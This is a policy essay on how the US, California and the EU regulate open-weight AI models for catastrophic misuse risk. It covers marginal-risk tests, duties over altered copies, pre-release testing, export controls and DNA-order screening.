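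In effect, NTIA put the burden of proof on people who wanted restrictions, at least for the models of 2024. That was defensible given the controlled studies of the time, though they were limited. The weakness was that NTIA didn't specify in advance what evidence would justify changing its position. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and NTIA's recommendations were never binding. CAISI, also part of the Commerce Department, now does some of the monitoring, but there is no federal rule specifying which test result would lead to a restriction.

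### California's attempt to cover altered copies

In August 2024 California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as a CBRN attack with mass casualties, and take reasonable care to prevent such harm.

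This duty extended to altered copies. A model retrained with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations still counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer had to have taken reasonable care over it. Only someone who used at least that much computing, and spent more than $10 million on it, became responsible for the new version. Removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing and money, so a developer would have had to consider versions without refusals before publishing any weights.

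Companies that publish weights objected that they can't control what other people do with them. The bill partly allowed for this, since its shutdown requirement covered only the copies a developer controlled. But the developer is the last party able to act before the copies are beyond anyone's control, which is a good reason to give it some responsibility.

SB 1047 had its own marginal-risk test, which excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find outside the models the bill covered. A developer could have cited textbooks, websites or small AI models as other sources, but not a rival's equally large model.

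Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, mainly because it singled out models by their size and cost when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, but has nothing like SB 1047's duty of care over altered copies. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information publicly available in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. This is close to a pre-AI baseline, so developers can't discount information their model provides just because an earlier open model already provides it.

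California has since begun to regulate the people who check AI models. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws, one on certifying independent AI evaluators and the other on registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

### Europe's duties for the largest open models

The EU has the most demanding rules in force. Its AI Act exempts developers of open models from some paperwork unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since August 2025 the developer of such a model, open or closed, has had to test it (including by simulating attacks), reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

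A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 gives developers one way to show that they comply with the Act. Its measures include safeguards robust enough to withstand hostile retraining, taking into account how the developer releases the model. This is a demanding standard for an open-weight model. Meta refused to sign the code, and no Chinese company was among the first signatories, but all these companies must still obey the Act when they offer models in the EU.

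Under the Act, these duties depend on whether a model's capabilities match those of the most advanced models, rather than on marginal risk in the American sense, which is what the model adds to a search engine or to last year's release. This partly avoids the problem of small steps. But a developer can argue that a model above the computing threshold isn't among the most advanced, and that argument gets easier to make as more capable models come out, even though the older model can help an attacker as much as before.

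The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission power, from August 2026, to fine developers and to order them to withdraw or recall a model. Recalling an open model would remove only the official download. The rules also don't cover many of the people who alter models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only after using about a third as much computing as the original training, and removing refusals takes far less.

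### From misuse to competition

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 treated open models mainly as an asset. It said that they could become global standards, that the United States needed leading ones of its own, and that the decision to publish weights was fundamentally up to the developer. It didn't specify a level of marginal risk at which developers would lose that choice.

The plan treated biological weapons as a serious risk and called for CAISI to test leading models for it. But its main remedy was to require federally funded institutions to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers. This restricts access to physical materials, so it works whether or not a model refuses.

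China's lead in open models then became the main concern. In October 2026, the three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (Revell, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese firms "distill" American closed models, meaning they train their own models on the outputs. Bessent called for more American open models in response.

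Two weeks earlier, Congress had advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes the bill's aims as encouraging the use of American open models and publicising the risks of those from foreign adversaries. The newspaper argues that the bill reflects deep anxiety about China's rise and a habit of turning technology into a geopolitical contest. Global Times has an obvious interest in saying so, but the bill's stated aims do fit that description better than a concern about terrorism.

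Two House committees issued the fullest official statement, a joint report, on 20 November 2026. *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026) announced the results of an investigation that began in April. The investigation examined where the models come from, how Chinese firms train them and why American companies adopt them. The committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

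The foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, compares Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which American carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later spent $5 billion to replace. The report's five main findings concern adoption, price, copying from American models, dependence on China, and security, and none of their headings mentions biological or chemical weapons. The foreword does warn that anybody can strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese model for a few thousand dollars of computing, but the warning is about hacking.

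The report's 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models for federal contracts and in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). The two chairmen also want American developers of open models to get access to federal computing resources.

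These measures might well reduce dependence on China. They would hardly affect a person planning mass violence, because federal contracting rules don't apply to someone who isn't seeking a contract, and Chinese models would be as easy to download as before. A successful American programme would give that person another capable model to use. Testing is the exception, because knowing what Chinese models can do helps both to reduce dependence on China and to prevent mass violence.

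### The position in late 2026

Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), is the main federal policy on releasing powerful models. It sets up a voluntary arrangement in which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test. An official told CBS News that the arrangement was final by August (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

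The test measures only hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at biology but ordinary at hacking wouldn't qualify, however much it might help someone make a weapon. The section on releases also states that it does not authorise a compulsory licence for developing or publishing models.

Yet ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department issued a directive requiring an export licence before any foreign person could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States, as Khawam explains. Anthropic switched off both models in response. The directive doesn't strictly contradict the order, because the order's disclaimer covers only its own section and export law is a separate power. Still, the government's most forceful intervention against a model that year targeted two closed models, whose provider could comply.

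In September the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump. Lau and colleagues write that it commits their companies to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. No Chinese developer signed, so the accord doesn't cover the companies that publish most of the strongest open models.

Congress has passed no binding safeguards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a draft bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would override state AI laws for three years, and that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Depending on the final wording, such a law could suspend SB 53 or a similar law in New York. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July, House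 members proposed audits and transparency reports for leading developers.

A second July bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, according to *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The bill responded to an incident with OpenAI's systems, which can be shut down, but it could work on an open model only before publication. In September, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills. Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

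Lawmakers have also written bills specifically about AI and biological weapons, but these would not restrict the release of weights. A 2023 bill by Senators Edward Markey and Ted Budd would have made the health department assess whether AI, including open-source models, could help people develop such weapons. It lapsed when that Congress ended. A more recent bill, by Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar, would make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders.

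### Checking a model before release

Most proposals short of a ban would change what a developer has to do before publishing a model. The simplest would require developers to test altered versions of the model, as OpenAI did voluntarily with gpt-oss. Such tests cover the model an attacker would use, and they happen while the developer can still decide not to publish. They also cost little compared with training a leading model.

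Nobody has agreed on a pass mark for these tests. OpenAI wouldn't publish its thresholds, and Reflection compared Beam only with other open models. If developers had to run a test but could judge the results themselves, they might write longer reports and release the same models. Smaller companies would also struggle to match OpenAI's effort, and thieves might want the model with its refusals removed. These problems are reasons to have outside evaluators do the most sensitive work and to limit the testing requirement to the strongest models, but they don't justify continuing to test only the version that refuses.

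Under staged release, a developer would first offer a model as a hosted service and publish the weights later. Outsiders could study the model while the developer could still withdraw it. Moonshot did this on a small scale with Kimi K3.

How useful a delay is depends on what happens during it. Kimi K3's 11-day delay was long enough for some government hacking tests, but even a three-month delay would end well before a laboratory trial like Active Site's produced results. Waiting also costs a developer money, and it protects nobody if a competitor publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. Tying a delay to specific evidence, such as a completed worst-case test, makes more sense than setting a fixed number of weeks.

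Governments could also reward testing instead of requiring it, through a liability safe harbour that gives developers who pass approved tests some protection from lawsuits if a stranger later misuses the model. Gopal and colleagues, by contrast, wanted developers in 2023 to be liable for catastrophes and insured against them. A safe harbour would give responsible companies some certainty and a reason to invite outside testing. But developers would have less reason to look for dangers the approved tests don't cover, and victims of anything the tests missed would lose a way to claim compensation. Because current tests are uncertain, full immunity seems premature. Courts could instead treat good testing as evidence of reasonable care.

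The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, from October 2026, proposes giving leading American companies the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate on security, including against distillation. In return, the companies would agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

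This plan is attractive partly because it makes the evaluation a condition of release, but it also creates pressure to release models on schedule. A company that had promised regular releases would lose its legal protection if it missed one, and developers who planned around the schedule would complain about every delay. The evaluators would need enough independence to reject models repeatedly, and a company whose model failed would have to be excused from that release.

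### Acting after release

Once weights are public, governments can regulate only the places where people get them and the computers they run on. A law could require hosting sites to remove versions altered to help with weapons, or to check who downloads them. Most people use a few well-known sites, so removal would hinder many casual bad actors. The law would also leave the original model available to hospitals and universities.

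It is hard to decide which files to remove. Many people want a model without refusals for harmless reasons. A host can't run expert biology tests on thousands of uploads, so it would probably judge them by their descriptions, which uploaders can change. A motivated person can also look elsewhere for a removed model. A narrow duty to act on credible reports about the strongest models would be easier to justify than a duty to inspect everything.

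Export controls have a similar limit, because American export law generally doesn't apply to published information. Khawam argues that they can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. In January 2025 the Biden administration restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models but expressly exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models trained with less computing power than the largest open model, reasoning that guarding them would achieve little. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule.

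Controls on chips or rented computing power could affect open models indirectly. They might slow the training of new models abroad, and they might limit who can run the strongest existing ones, which need far more hardware than an ordinary person owns. But these controls are aimed at states and companies. A small group renting a few machines to run a finished model would look much like any other customer, and a provider could tell them apart only by intruding on every customer's work.

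### Whether a restriction only moves users

A common objection to limiting American open releases is that people will use Chinese models instead. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that closed American models can't fully replace open ones, because businesses and researchers want models they can run and modify themselves, often at lower cost. If American companies stopped releasing open models, Hedlin writes, more of the world would use Chinese ones, some of which may be more dangerous, and malicious people could download those too.

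The objection is strong today because Chinese developers are ahead in open models. Suppose that, on an invented scale of dangerous ability, the best Chinese open model scores 70 and the best American one scores 65. Banning the American model would deprive legitimate users of a choice without improving safety against attackers willing to use a Chinese model, because they could still use the one that scores 70.

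If the American model scored 80, though, a ban would hold the maximum at 70 until a Chinese developer caught up. This is the main reply, and it works only if the American model is ahead. American officials and many companies now want the United States to lead in open models. If they succeed, an American release will raise the maximum, and people will no longer be able to excuse it by saying that Chinese models are just as good.

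If Chinese companies build much of their progress on the outputs of American closed models, as the two House committees believe, then protecting those models better might also slow Chinese open releases. Beijing may also reduce the supply. The House Homeland Security Committee notes reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models.

Hedlin prefers subsidy to restriction. He proposes that the government commit in advance to pay tens of billions of dollars to American companies that deliver open models meeting set standards of performance and safety. Federal agencies would favour these models when buying AI, and developers of closed models could sell developers of open models the right to train on closed models' outputs. Hedlin also argues that an agreement with China would be easier if both countries had leading open models, because each would then give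 up something comparable.

The argument about negotiations is persuasive, but the plan depends mostly on its safety standard. Hedlin hopes American researchers will produce safeguards that nobody can easily remove, but they haven't done so yet. If developers were funded for both performance, which they can deliver, and safety, which they can't yet demonstrate, they would probably produce stronger open models with the usual refusal training.

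### Screening DNA orders and what experts expect of it

Screening DNA orders avoids many of these problems because buyers face the same check whether they got help from a Chinese model with its refusals removed, a closed American model or a textbook. Companies that make DNA to order compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to screening standards for suppliers to federally funded researchers, and in May 2025 Trump told officials to revise or replace them.

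Much screening has been voluntary, so the companies that do it bear the cost and may lose customers to those that don't. A legal requirement would help the companies that screen, but it would also add some cost and delay for legitimate laboratories. Other countries would need similar rules, or customers could order from abroad, just as model users can switch to foreign models. Screening does nothing about chemical or conventional attacks and can't be the only defence against biological ones, but it interferes with far fewer people than a limit on open models would.

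*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* is a rare attempt to quantify the effect of these measures. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 people with strong forecasting records, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 killing more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

The experts then imagined that AI had enabled half of non-experts to complete a difficult virology laboratory task, and their median estimate rose to 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% when they added two policies to that scenario, which eliminated about nine-tenths of the increase. One required leading models to be closed and have safeguards against users talking them out of refusing, and the other had major economies require DNA companies to screen customers and orders. Taken literally, that drop of 0.85 percentage points would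 mean at least 850 fewer deaths a year on average.

This exercise combined closed weights and better safeguards in a single policy, so the result can't show what closing the weights would achieve alone. Its assumption about what non-experts could do was also extreme, far beyond what novices managed in Active Site's trial.

The experts' record is another reason for caution. They said the risk would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which most of them didn't expect until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so within months of the survey. But well after o3's result, the same institute questioned a different group about Active Site's trial, and their median estimate for a similar disaster was still 0.3%. Either the second group disagreed with the first, or people raise their estimates less after a milestone than they predict beforehand.

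The part of the forecast about closed weights is now the least reliable. Open models have become much more capable since the experts answered. Requiring future models to be closed wouldn't remove the ones people already have, but mandatory screening could still affect people who have them.
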